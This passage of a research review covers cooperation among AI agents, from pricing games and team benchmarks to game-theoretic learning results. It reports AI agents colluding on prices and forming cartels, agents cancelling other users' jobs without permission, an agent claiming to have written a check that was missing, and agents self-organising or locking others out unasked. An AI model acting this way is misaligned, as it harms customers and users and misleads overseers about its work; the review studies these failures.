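| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learner still learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learner with learning off | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
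| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in model size barely mattered because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Three sellers charged higher prices than two did, but took longer to settle. In a further test with GPT-5-mini, the agents also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Keppo and colleagues do not claim to know how their agents colluded, and argue that high prices harm customers whatever the agents' reasoning.

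In August 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents, which sold goods with the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents colluded explicitly. In the first round, one warned the others that a price war would hurt everybody's margins, and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

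The result with the private channel is clear, because the agents wrote down their agreement. The other result is harder to judge, because sellers with equal costs may also charge equal prices when they compete, and Anthropic does not report how far prices or profits exceeded the competitive level.

### Why sellers succeed where others fail

A seller tempted to undercut its rivals faces much the same dilemma as a player in Harvest tempted to take the last apple. Sellers have cooperated more easily, and researchers have tested some of the differences that could explain why.

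The clearest evidence concerns visible prices, since a seller can respond to a price cut only if it sees one. Q-learners that could not remember past prices competed. Language-model sellers raised prices by 22%, but by only 7% when one seller had less market data. In OpenHarvest, the agents that depleted the orchard saw only part of what the others did.

Sellers also have few actions to choose from. When Calvano and colleagues raised the number of prices from 15 to 100, the profit gain fell from 85% to 70%. Language-model sellers could choose prices much more freely and still colluded, so a short list of prices seems to help collusion but isn't necessary for it. In every version of the pricing game, however, sellers only pick one number, while Cleanup is difficult because players have to discover long sequences of useful movements.

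Quick feedback is a plausible explanation, but it has less support. A seller learns its profit after every round, whereas the damage from overpicking in Harvest appears much later. Random changes in demand reduced the Q-learners' profit gain to 70–80%. These changes made feedback noisier without delaying it, so they don't test the effect of delay, which is the difference that matters most in Harvest.

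The effect of using identical models depends on the kind of agent. Two Q-learners trained in separate runs fail to coordinate when paired, even though they have the same design, so a shared history matters more for them than similarity. Language models may get something like a shared history from their training on human writing, which includes economics textbooks, but Fish and colleagues consider it an open question which part of that training makes the models avoid price wars. Similarity can also hurt cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic found that agents that could talk to each other all chose the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

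Keppo and colleagues cite a study of real markets by Assad and others, in which margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing software. This fits the idea that similar sellers collude more easily, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because such market data usually can't show what kept prices high.

Agents can collude without sharing a goal. Each seller's only objective in these experiments was its own profit, and it could gain, at least for a round, by undercutting the others. Similar goals strengthen collusion, since the price rise was half as large when one seller was patient and the other short-sighted.

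It is less clear what large groups need in order to coordinate. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how, in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI test agents that were supposed to work independently organised itself over a message board. The incident shows that agents can coordinate at scale without anyone asking them to, but it was not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much similar goals, similar training and the message board each contributed.

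Training also affects whether agents collude. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how Claude began to form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and to training meant to make Claude harder for other agents to exploit. The cartels disappeared when Anthropic left both kinds of training out of Opus 4.8. Because it removed them together, the comparison does not show which was responsible, or whether developers can teach agents to resist exploitation without also encouraging collusion.

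## Teams of language-model agents on practical tasks

The cartels in Vending Bench Arena had to agree on little more than prices. Agents that jointly write software or manage a calendar have to make many pieces of work fit together, and they have often done worse than one agent doing the whole job.

### A catalogue of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, tested seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents on more than 200 tasks. Depending on the framework, between 41% and 86.7% of attempts failed. Six experts studied traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share in a set of just over 200 traces:

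- Specification issues (42%): problems with how the system defines or follows the task, such as an agent that repeats finished steps.
- Inter-agent misalignment (37%): breakdowns between agents, such as one that restarts a conversation halfway through.
- Task verification (21%): missing or inadequate checks of the result.

Only the second group is clearly about cooperation. A lone agent can also repeat a step or skip a check, so these figures don't show how many of the failures would disappear if one agent did the whole task. The models were older than any discussed below.

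### Two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents with lone agents on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent in a pair has to add a different feature to the same program. For example, one makes images editable while the other adds backups to the process that saves them. The researchers confirmed that the features were compatible by writing a solution for each program that contained all of them. But the separate solutions they wrote for the two features conflicted in 77% of the tasks, so agents that ignored each other were likely to write conflicting code.

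The two agents work on separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. At the end, the researchers merge the agents' changes and test both features. For comparison, they also have one agent write both features.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a lone agent. Across all five models, working in pairs lowered the success rate by an average of 30%. The gap between pairs and lone agents was smaller for two weaker Qwen models, which seldom succeeded even alone. It was also smaller for very easy and very hard tasks than for those in between. A small gap can therefore mean that agents coordinate well or that they could not do the work even alone, and the gap may grow for a while as models improve.

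In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, as in the main design, success would fall even if coordination got no worse, because more code has to work. If each feature worked 83% of the time, independently of the others, the success rates would be about 69%, 57% and 47%. The actual fall was steeper, so adding agents probably made coordination harder.

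Letting agents send messages made no significant difference to their success, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. It did reduce conflicting edits. Pairs that started with a plan had conflicts in 29% of tasks, compared with 52% for the others. But many pairs discussed where to edit and not what the code should do. One pair agreed on who would change which lines but never discussed the values their code would use, and the combined program failed.

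Khatua and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in 50 failed attempts. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but did not account for the partner's code. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. One said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Unlike a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, this agent gained nothing by breaking its promise. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

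The separate copies made the task harder than much ordinary teamwork, because the agents could not check a partner's claim by looking at the partner's code, as programmers usually can. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste short extracts of their code into messages so that partners can check their promises. The benchmark also gives no credit for finishing sooner, although speed is one of the main reasons for dividing work.

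### When extra agents help

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that coordination overhead often cancels the benefit of collaboration. But only two of those papers were mainly about coordination, and the effect of adding agents depends heavily on the task.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a lone agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program collected their answers. In the others, they took instructions from a lead agent, debated with one another, or did both. Teams often do well in such comparisons simply because they use more computation, so the researchers gave lone agents more rounds of reasoning.

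The table shows the average success rate of lone agents and the relative change for the worst and best kinds of team.

| Task | Lone agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations, and a lead agent combines their findings. In the Minecraft task, the steps depend on one another. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory check to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory. It then used much of its limited computation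 on messages.

Across all the experiments, teams did 0.3% worse than lone agents on average, but that average combines large gains and large losses. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a lone agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since lone agents succeeded well over 45% of the time on office tasks, yet one kind of team still did better. On a set of command-line tasks, lone agents succeeded only 34% of the time, but adding a lead agent and helpers reduced success by 19%. Teams also help less when lone agents do well partly because there is less room to improve, as a success rate of 90% can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

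The paper also reports that teams without communication amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a lead, but these figures are estimates of the extra work caused by mistakes. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as lone agents.

### Dividing a search and building a game

Anthropic gave 45 agents a task even easier to divide than financial analysis. They searched 15 open-source software projects for a certain kind of fault. The agents coordinated through a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Anthropic compared this team with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone.

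The team of agents running Mythos Preview found 266 faults using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But Anthropic had limited the independent agents to the core code, while the team could search anywhere, and about half of the team's finds were outside the core. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per find. The experiment therefore does not show that communicating made the agents much better at searching the same code.

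The team did divide its work usefully. Agents built tools, specialised in particular kinds of fault and chose promising places to look. Only 12 faults turned up in both searches, so the two together found far more than the independent search alone. The task was also forgiving, because an agent that missed a fault did no damage to the other agents' work.

Mistakes matter more when agents build a computer game because the parts depend on one another. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. It tested five Claude models with three sets of instructions. One set left the agents to form their own teams, another prescribed the types of team, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

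Anthropic counted how many of the agents' proposed changes to the shared program ended up in the main version. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but few ended up in the main version because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. With newer models, most proposals ended up in the main version.

Anthropic also measured how much code the agents shared. For each file an agent worked on, it calculated the proportion written by others, then averaged these figures with more weight on files that the agent had mostly written itself. Suppose an agent wrote all of one file and 20% of another. Its score is

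(1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.13

By this measure, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a fair amount of code and completed most of its proposals.

Keeping to separate files is not necessarily a failure. Successful pairs in CooperBench also divided the code, and human programmers are often responsible for particular parts of a program. Dividing the code becomes a problem when a good result requires several people to change the same part. We cannot tell from this experiment whether sharing more code would have helped, because every team built a bad game and Anthropic reports no score for a single agent. However, counting conflicts alone would make these models look more cooperative than they were.

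### Separate users and a shared budget

In each of these teams, the agents shared a task. Agents that work for different people can fail in other ways, because what one user wants may harm another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures of such agents with those listed by Cemri and colleagues. Some failures on that list, such as resetting a shared conversation, do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. Such agents also have failures that arise only because they have separate users or private information.

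In "Worse Together", Paliskara and colleagues tested this situation in 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator serving all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages, and others, called silent teams, could not.

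The overnight token-budget scenario from the first section shows what the agents had to do. The four researchers' jobs need almost three times the budget of 100 million tokens:

- Nadia's 40 jobs need 72 million tokens and provide evidence for a launch decision on Monday.
- Viktor's ten jobs, for a research paper, need 54 million, and the later ones add less than the first few.
- Omar's 40 routine checks need 72 million, and he is happy to drop some.
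- Rosa's two-stage job needs 90 million and can wait until Friday.

A sensible plan is to run all of Nadia's jobs and Viktor's first five, which need 99 million tokens, and postpone the rest. But all the jobs start automatically, and if nobody intervened, they would use up the budget in a little over five hours. Most need fifteen hours to finish, so the users would have almost no finished work by morning. Any two of the four users' queues together exceed the budget, so at least three agents have to cut their own user's work unless one of them cancels somebody else's.

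The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result, averaged over all the token-budget scenarios.

| | Silent team | Team with messages | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

The coordinator had an important advantage, because its first message described every user's jobs and explained why they mattered. A team's agents could see one another's jobs on a dashboard, but each initially knew only its own user's reasons and had to ask the others for theirs or guess. The gap therefore includes losses from having to share information as well as from having to agree on a plan. A shortage of computation is unlikely to explain it, because the agents themselves had no token limit.

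In larger teams, a smaller share of the agents did any work. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took at least one action, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from between two and three to fewer than two. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues found that the lower scores of larger teams correlated with lower participation, later starts and especially tokens spent on unfinished jobs. The correlation doesn't establish a cause, and the larger teams also faced different scenarios, but it fits the example, where a good result requires several agents to cut their own jobs early.

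GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A score based on total value therefore rewards an agent for cancelling Omar's checks, whether or not Omar's agent had agreed. But agents that avoid interfering, as Opus 5 did, can still waste the budget if none of them takes charge.

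Adding a team lead raised the score by 13 to 57 points, across every version of the lead and every team size. The lead had no jobs of its own and either controlled all the jobs or advised the other agents. Leads with an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value also beat the coordinator in scenarios with four or eight users. That comparison is not quite fair, because the lead was told to put the budget where it would do most good and not to divide it equally, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. The researchers also had to discard many of the Sonnet 5 runs because of technical errors.

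In a related test with a queue for software changes, four users each wanted a change in the program before a release deadline, but there was not enough time to test all four. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value and coordinators a little over 90%. When everyone knew the release manager's priorities and the lead began by dropping the least important change, teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the priorities.

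### Urgent patients and group orders

In the fully booked clinic, an agent succeeds if it books its urgent patient before a deadline and finds a new appointment for whoever had the slot. One call provides all the facts about the patient's condition in half the scenarios, and the facts arrive over two to five calls in the rest. The table compares success rates for coordinators and for teams with messages.

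| | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

For Sonnet and the GPT models, most of the gap appears only when the facts arrive over several calls. Opus 5 teams do about equally badly whether or not the facts arrive that way, so scattered information can't be their main problem. Their agents often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 more often suggested an alternative, such as a waiting list or the emergency department.

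Messaging sometimes reduced teams' success. In the runs that allowed a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them. The agents without messages could still share information through patient notes and the calendar, which seems to have been enough.

The most effective instructions told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on relevant information even if another caller supplied it, and to make the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, as mentioned in the first section, and Sonnet 5 teams from 65.3% to 91.8%. The Sonnet 5 coordinator reached 74.2%, but the coordinators did not receive these instructions and might have improved too. For Opus 5, all three sets of instructions tested worked about equally well, and all included the rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere.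 Most of its improvement therefore probably came from a clearer booking policy rather than better coordination. Sonnet 5 teams did benefit from the instruction about other callers, reaching 92% with it and 83% when a different instruction replaced it.

In the last setting, groups of people order food, reserve a table or book a trip through personal assistants. One user makes a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams whose agents could message each other.

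Many of these failures happened because agents could place an order while messages were still waiting. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had entered its context in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed cases without changes, Opus 5 honoured the request 45.5% of the time. When the software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, the rate rose to 73.1%. For Sonnet 5, it rose from 30.3% to 62.3%. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

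Some problems remained even when agents read the messages. In about two thirds to three quarters of team runs, at least one agent made an edit that went against the special request, such as removing the item that the user wanted. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. A Claude model identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human judgements.

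### Does capability bring coordination?

One view is that these losses will shrink as models improve, and that prompts or training can remove the rest. Several results support this view. In "The Collaboration Tax", stronger models lost less when they solved puzzles in pairs, and Mythos 5 did far better than other Claude models when the decisive facts were split among a group. Newer Claude models also completed more of their changes to the game. With the shared token budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 47% of their coordinator's score and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 38%.

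The other view is that coordination is a separate disposition, which a model can lack however capable it is. Anthropic concluded that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. Diyi Yang, senior author of CooperBench, argues in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the main bottleneck is social intelligence rather than coding skill. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better models will not be enough because even skilled people fail in a badly structured organisation.

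The clinic provides some of the best evidence for this second view. When facts arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol was the best coordinator but lost 36 points when the work was split among separate agents, more than any other model. When all the facts arrived in one call, Sonnet 5 teams beat Opus 5 teams, although Opus is larger and generally stronger. In the game experiment, Sonnet 5 shared code while Mythos Preview mostly did not. When agents had incompatible instructions, the Mythos models also sometimes locked other agents out before making peace.

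None of these comparisons isolates capability, because the models also differ in their training. Sonnet 5 was the newest model in the game experiment, so its tendency to share code may come from recent training. If so, developers can teach coordination, but a more capable model might not learn it without that training. This explanation draws on both views and fits the evidence better than the claim that capability alone will close the gap.

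It is less clear how much prompts can help. Khatua and colleagues found that better prompts brought only marginal improvements in CooperBench. The large gains in "Worse Together" came after the researchers studied particular failures and wrote instructions or software to prevent them. The models could therefore do much better than they did by default, but each remedy suited one setting. A rule about urgent appointments, for example, would not help agents divide a token budget.

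Another reason for caution is that several of these studies have ties to companies whose models they tested. Anthropic tested only its own models in the search and game experiments. "Worse Together" came out of an Anthropic research programme and has an Anthropic co-author, but it also tested competitors' models and calculates its main scores from logs. CooperBench comes from Stanford and the software company SAP, but the models it tested date from 2025. Kim and colleagues work mainly at Google and tested Google's models alongside others. A fairer test of capability would compare successive versions of one model, with the same instructions for coordinators and teams and the same limit on computation.

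Even a reliable remedy may need someone with the authority to apply it. A company can appoint a lead for its own agents, and a clinic can change its booking software. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents meeting by chance in a shared workspace may have neither a lead nor common instructions.

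## Why learning misses outcomes that theory allows

Agents with neither a lead nor common instructions have to find a good arrangement for themselves. The argument for expecting capable agents to manage this has six steps:

1. Some outcome would leave every agent better off than the one they would otherwise reach.
2. That outcome can be an equilibrium, so that no agent gains by departing from it alone.
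3. Capable agents will recognise it.
4. If there are several such outcomes, the agents will all select the same one.
5. Their learning will take them there.
6. They will still cooperate after a change of partner.

The usual theorems show only that a better outcome exists and that it can be made stable, and they hold only under certain conditions. Fearon showed that if fighting is costly, some settlement is better for both sides. The folk theorem shows that repeated play can make a better outcome stable, and binding contracts and programs that read each other's code can do the same. To prove such a result, a theorist describes a set of strategies and checks that no player gains by changing its own. The theorist does not have to explain how the players came to use those strategies, or why they chose them over another set that passes the same check.

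### Two learners in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt from the first section, hunting hare is worth 3, and hunting stag is worth 4 if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. Suppose two agents hunt stag with probabilities *p* and *q*. Agent 1's average payoff is

V₁ = 4*pq* + 3(1 − *p*)

A gradient learner changes *p* in whichever direction raises V₁. The rate at which V₁ changes with *p* is

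4*q* − 3

so agent 1 learns to hunt stag more often only if *q* is above 3/4. Agent 2's rate is 4*p* − 3. If both agents start from the same probability and learn at the same speed, they stay equal, and they reach the better equilibrium only if they start above 3/4.

Untrained agents that choose at random start with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag, where the rate is −1. If each step changes the probability by 0.05 times the rate, it falls to 0.45, 0.39 and then 0.32, and after seven steps the agents hunt only hare. Their average payoff rises from 2.5 to 3, so a developer who looked only at the reward might think that training had succeeded.

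If the agents start from different probabilities, the result depends on the sum *p* + *q*. The sum changes at a rate of 4(*p* + *q*) − 6, so it grows if it starts above 1.5 and shrinks if it starts below. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, both agents learn to hunt stag in only one case in eight. The threshold may differ for agents that represent their policies differently, but for identical agents it is still a probability of 3/4.

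The payoffs alone don't explain this result. If we train both agents on their combined reward, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are still equilibria. But the learning rate becomes 8*q* − 3, which is positive whenever *q* is above 3/8, so two agents that start at 0.5 now learn to hunt stag.

A designer can also change how agents treat risk without changing the rewards. If an agent valued each payoff at its cube, stag would be worth 64*q* and hare 27, and the agent would learn to hunt stag whenever *q* was above about 0.42. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies this kind of intervention in a population of learners and derives how many agents a planner would have to change, and by how much, to make the better equilibrium the only one that learning selects in the long run.

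### A partner that keeps changing

Now suppose agent 1 starts at 0.9 and agent 2 at 0.5. Agent 2 has a reliable partner, so hunting stag is worth 3.6 to it and it learns to hunt stag more. Agent 1 learns to hunt stag less because its partner is unreliable. After four steps, agent 1 has fallen to 0.73 and agent 2 has risen to only 0.56. Hunting stag is now worth 2.9 to agent 2, so it starts to hunt stag less too, and both agents end up hunting hare.

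The stags and hares are the same as before, but from an independent learner's point of view the environment has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It makes old experience misleading, since agent 2's early hunts suggest a value of 3.6 for an action that is now worth much less. Agent 2 also helped cause the change here, because its own unreliability made agent 1 less reliable.

Once both agents hunt hare, exploring doesn't help them much. If each independently tries stag in 5% of its hunts, both try it together in only one hunt in 400. An agent that tries stag has a partner doing the same only 5% of the time, so it earns 0.2 on average, compared with 3 for hare. More experience therefore reinforces its choice of hare. If four hunters are needed, an agent that tries stag finds the other three doing the same in only one of every 8,000 attempts on average.

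A lone learner can discover that a new route to work is faster just by trying it. In a stag hunt, a hunter can discover the value of hunting stag only if its partner often tries it at the same time. Independent learners have no way to arrange this, for example by agreeing to hunt only stag for a week. Training also tends to start with the most random behaviour, when partners are least reliable and hunting hare is the sensible choice.

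Agents that learn to hunt stag together may lose that outcome when they change partners. Suppose we train many pairs from random starting points, one pair in eight learns to hunt stag, and we then mix the agents. A stag hunter meets another stag hunter one time in eight and earns an average of 0.5, while hare hunters still earn 3. If a stag hunter and a hare hunter continue to learn together, their probabilities of hunting stag add up to 1, below the threshold of 1.5, so both end up hunting hare. As with the Hanabi agents, those that cooperated best with their training partners do worst with strangers.

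### What the impossibility results prove

Several theorems show that no learning method of a certain kind reaches an equilibrium in every game. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) called a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on what everybody is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. This includes independent learners but excludes LOLA, which uses the partner's payoffs to predict the partner's next step.

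Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule of the smooth, deterministic kind they studied is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. In one of their examples, three players sit in a circle, and each has two options and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, each player picks each option half the time.

Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that in the new equilibrium player 1 chooses its first option 51% of the time and the others stay at 50%. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must let player 1 stay at 51% in the new game. But player 1 doesn't know that player 3's payoffs have changed, so it would also stay at 51% in the original game, where it should return to 50%. The same is true of the other two players. No player tends to correct a small error on its own, and Hart and Mas-Colell showed that some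 small errors must then grow.

Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, studied the gradient methods used in machine learning. He called an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where no agent could improve by a small change to its own parameters, and if it avoids points where every agent would improve by moving in any direction. He then constructed a two-player game in which no point meets both conditions, so a reasonable algorithm must either cycle forever or diverge to ever larger losses.

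A simpler game of his shows how this happens. Two agents each control one number, *x* or *y*, and one agent's loss is the other's gain. Under ordinary gradient learning, the numbers change at these rates:

*x*: *x* − *y* − *x*³

*y*: *x* + *y* − *y*³

Both rates are zero only when *x* and *y* are zero. Near that point *x* and *y* spiral outwards, and far from it the cubed terms pull them back, so they keep circling. Letcher proved that ten existing methods, including LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping, almost never settle in this game if their learning steps are small enough. He also showed that a game can have a good resting point that learners almost always miss, because they reach it only if they start in a tiny region around it.

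Learning can fail to reach an equilibrium even when players know one another's payoffs. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) considered any rule under which the players' next strategies depend continuously on their current ones, and under which players who reach an equilibrium stay there. They showed that in one game, every such rule has starting points that don't lead to an equilibrium. The game's equilibria form a closed ring in the space of possible strategies, which has no hole. Moving every point of that space continuously onto the ring, while leaving the ring itself in place, would be like pressing a solid disc onto its own rim without tearing it, which is impossible.

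This theorem has important limits. Its game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact coincidences between payoffs, which almost all games lack. The theorem also uses a strict definition of convergence and does not cover learning rules with a random element. Even players who jump to random strategies will at some point come very close to an equilibrium, though this may take an extremely long time.

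Two of the same researchers have since narrowed the claim. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a trivial rule works in any non-degenerate game, which is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But someone has to calculate the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this for every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always reaches an equilibrium must include a step that cannot be computed efficiently. They proved this for two families of rules, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, but the general conjecture is open.

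*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives a positive result for a simple learning rule in games with many players and few actions each. At each step, a player either repeats its last action or switches to the best reply to what the others are doing. In all but a tiny fraction of such games that have an equilibrium in which no player randomises, players who follow this rule reach one.

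The impossibility theorems rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't establish how often learning fails in practice. Letcher said it was unknown whether his cycles occur in the large games that machine-learning researchers care about. More importantly, the theorems are about whether learners reach any equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell list kinds of game in which uncoupled learners can be sure of reaching one, including the corridor game, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that hunt hare or defect forever have converged to an equilibrium, but it is worse for both than cooperating. Most failures of cooperation among trained agents are like this, and the stag-hunt calculation explains them better than the impossibility theorems do.

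### Why a guarantee of no regret is not enough

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always using the best single action, if everyone else had acted just as they did. Many learning algorithms guarantee that average regret falls towards zero in every game, whatever the other players do.

If all players use such algorithms, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play, such as "both left half the time and both right half the time", in which no player would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not the reverse.

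The guarantee is that each player does no worse than its best fixed action, which can be a low standard. Two agents that always hunt hare have no regret, because either one would have earned nothing by hunting stag alone. The guaranteed payoff in the stag hunt is about 3 per hunt, which an agent can get without a partner. In the corridor game it is 0.5, the same as tossing coins.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee works against cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates for 100 rounds with a partner that plays tit-for-tat, and earns 300. The regret calculation keeps the partner's 100 cooperative moves fixed, so constant defection appears to earn 500. But the partner would have retaliated from the second round on, and the agent would have earned only 5 + 99 = 104. The agent therefore has a regret of 200 for not defecting, even though constant defection would have reduced its total by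 196. An algorithm that drives this kind of regret to zero must learn to defect almost all the time.

The guarantee also applies only to averages. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) noted in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, an earlier version of their paper, that the averages can converge while play cycles from round to round or is even chaotic. Two walkers who both switch sides every day could each use both sides equally often and still collide every time.

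Uncoupled learners can also reach correlated equilibria, in which players follow private recommendations from a common source, as drivers follow a traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell found it striking that learners can reach correlated equilibria but not always a Nash equilibrium, where players choose independently. They proposed, half seriously, a law of conservation of coordination, under which coordination has to come from either the kind of equilibrium or the way players learn.

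### Should we expect advanced agents to fail too?

One objection is that these results describe simple learners, while the theory of cooperation is about agents that can reason. Conitzer and Oesterheld set out to develop a game theory of "highly advanced AI agents", which might reason about a game before playing it, inspect one another's code and negotiate. Such agents would not have to discover the benefit of hunting stag by both happening to try it at once. One could say "let's hunt stag", and the other would have good reason to believe it, because in this version of the game a hunter who plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing by lying.

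This reply is convincing for games like the stag hunt. A single exchange of messages could replace recognising the better outcome, selecting it and learning to reach it. If so, we can learn little about agents that can talk from results on gradient learners that start at 0.5. Newer language models do coordinate better in several tests.

But agents can reason well and still hunt hare. A hunter who thinks its partner is only 60% likely to hunt stag is right to hunt hare. The Opus agents in OpenHarvest understood that apples needed time to regrow, but stopped waiting because they expected the others not to wait. A language model's expectations of others also come partly from training, so reasoning does not completely free it from its learning history. Present models also do not always reason as far as they could. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) found that they often limited how many steps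 ahead they reasoned, and sometimes used simple rules instead in more complex games. The models of 2026 may do this less.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that greater capability could even make things worse. Developers mostly train and test AI systems on material that does not react to them, such as fixed text collections and benchmarks. Once a system is in use, people, organisations and other AI systems respond to it, so its environment no longer matches the one it was trained for. Others also have more reason to change their behaviour when the system exploits old patterns more aggressively.

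In one imagined scenario, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco in 2027 make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't eat. Each system has done its job well, so making each one better at that job would not help.

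This is a position paper, and it argues for its main claim without testing it experimentally. The claim also depends on what "superintelligence" means. Trivedi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system can predict everything except how the world will respond to it. Such a system would cooperate badly, but a more capable system might not have this weakness, since predicting how rivals will respond is itself a skill. The paper gives good reason to doubt that training on fixed tasks will teach this skill, but less reason to think that agents which have it would fail.

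### When capable agents would still fight

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, looked at agents without this blind spot. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In one essay from the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton assumes that each agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. He argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, such agents end up in an outcome that all of them would like to exchange for another only if at least one of these is true:

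- They have private information and can't or won't reveal it.
- They can't credibly commit to a peaceful settlement.
- They miscoordinate, for example by making incompatible commitments.

In one of the implausible cases, both agents hunt hare. Clifton accepts that rational agents could do this but thinks it unlikely, whereas two simple learners did it from seven-eighths of the possible starting points. The likelihood of this outcome therefore depends heavily on the kind of agent.

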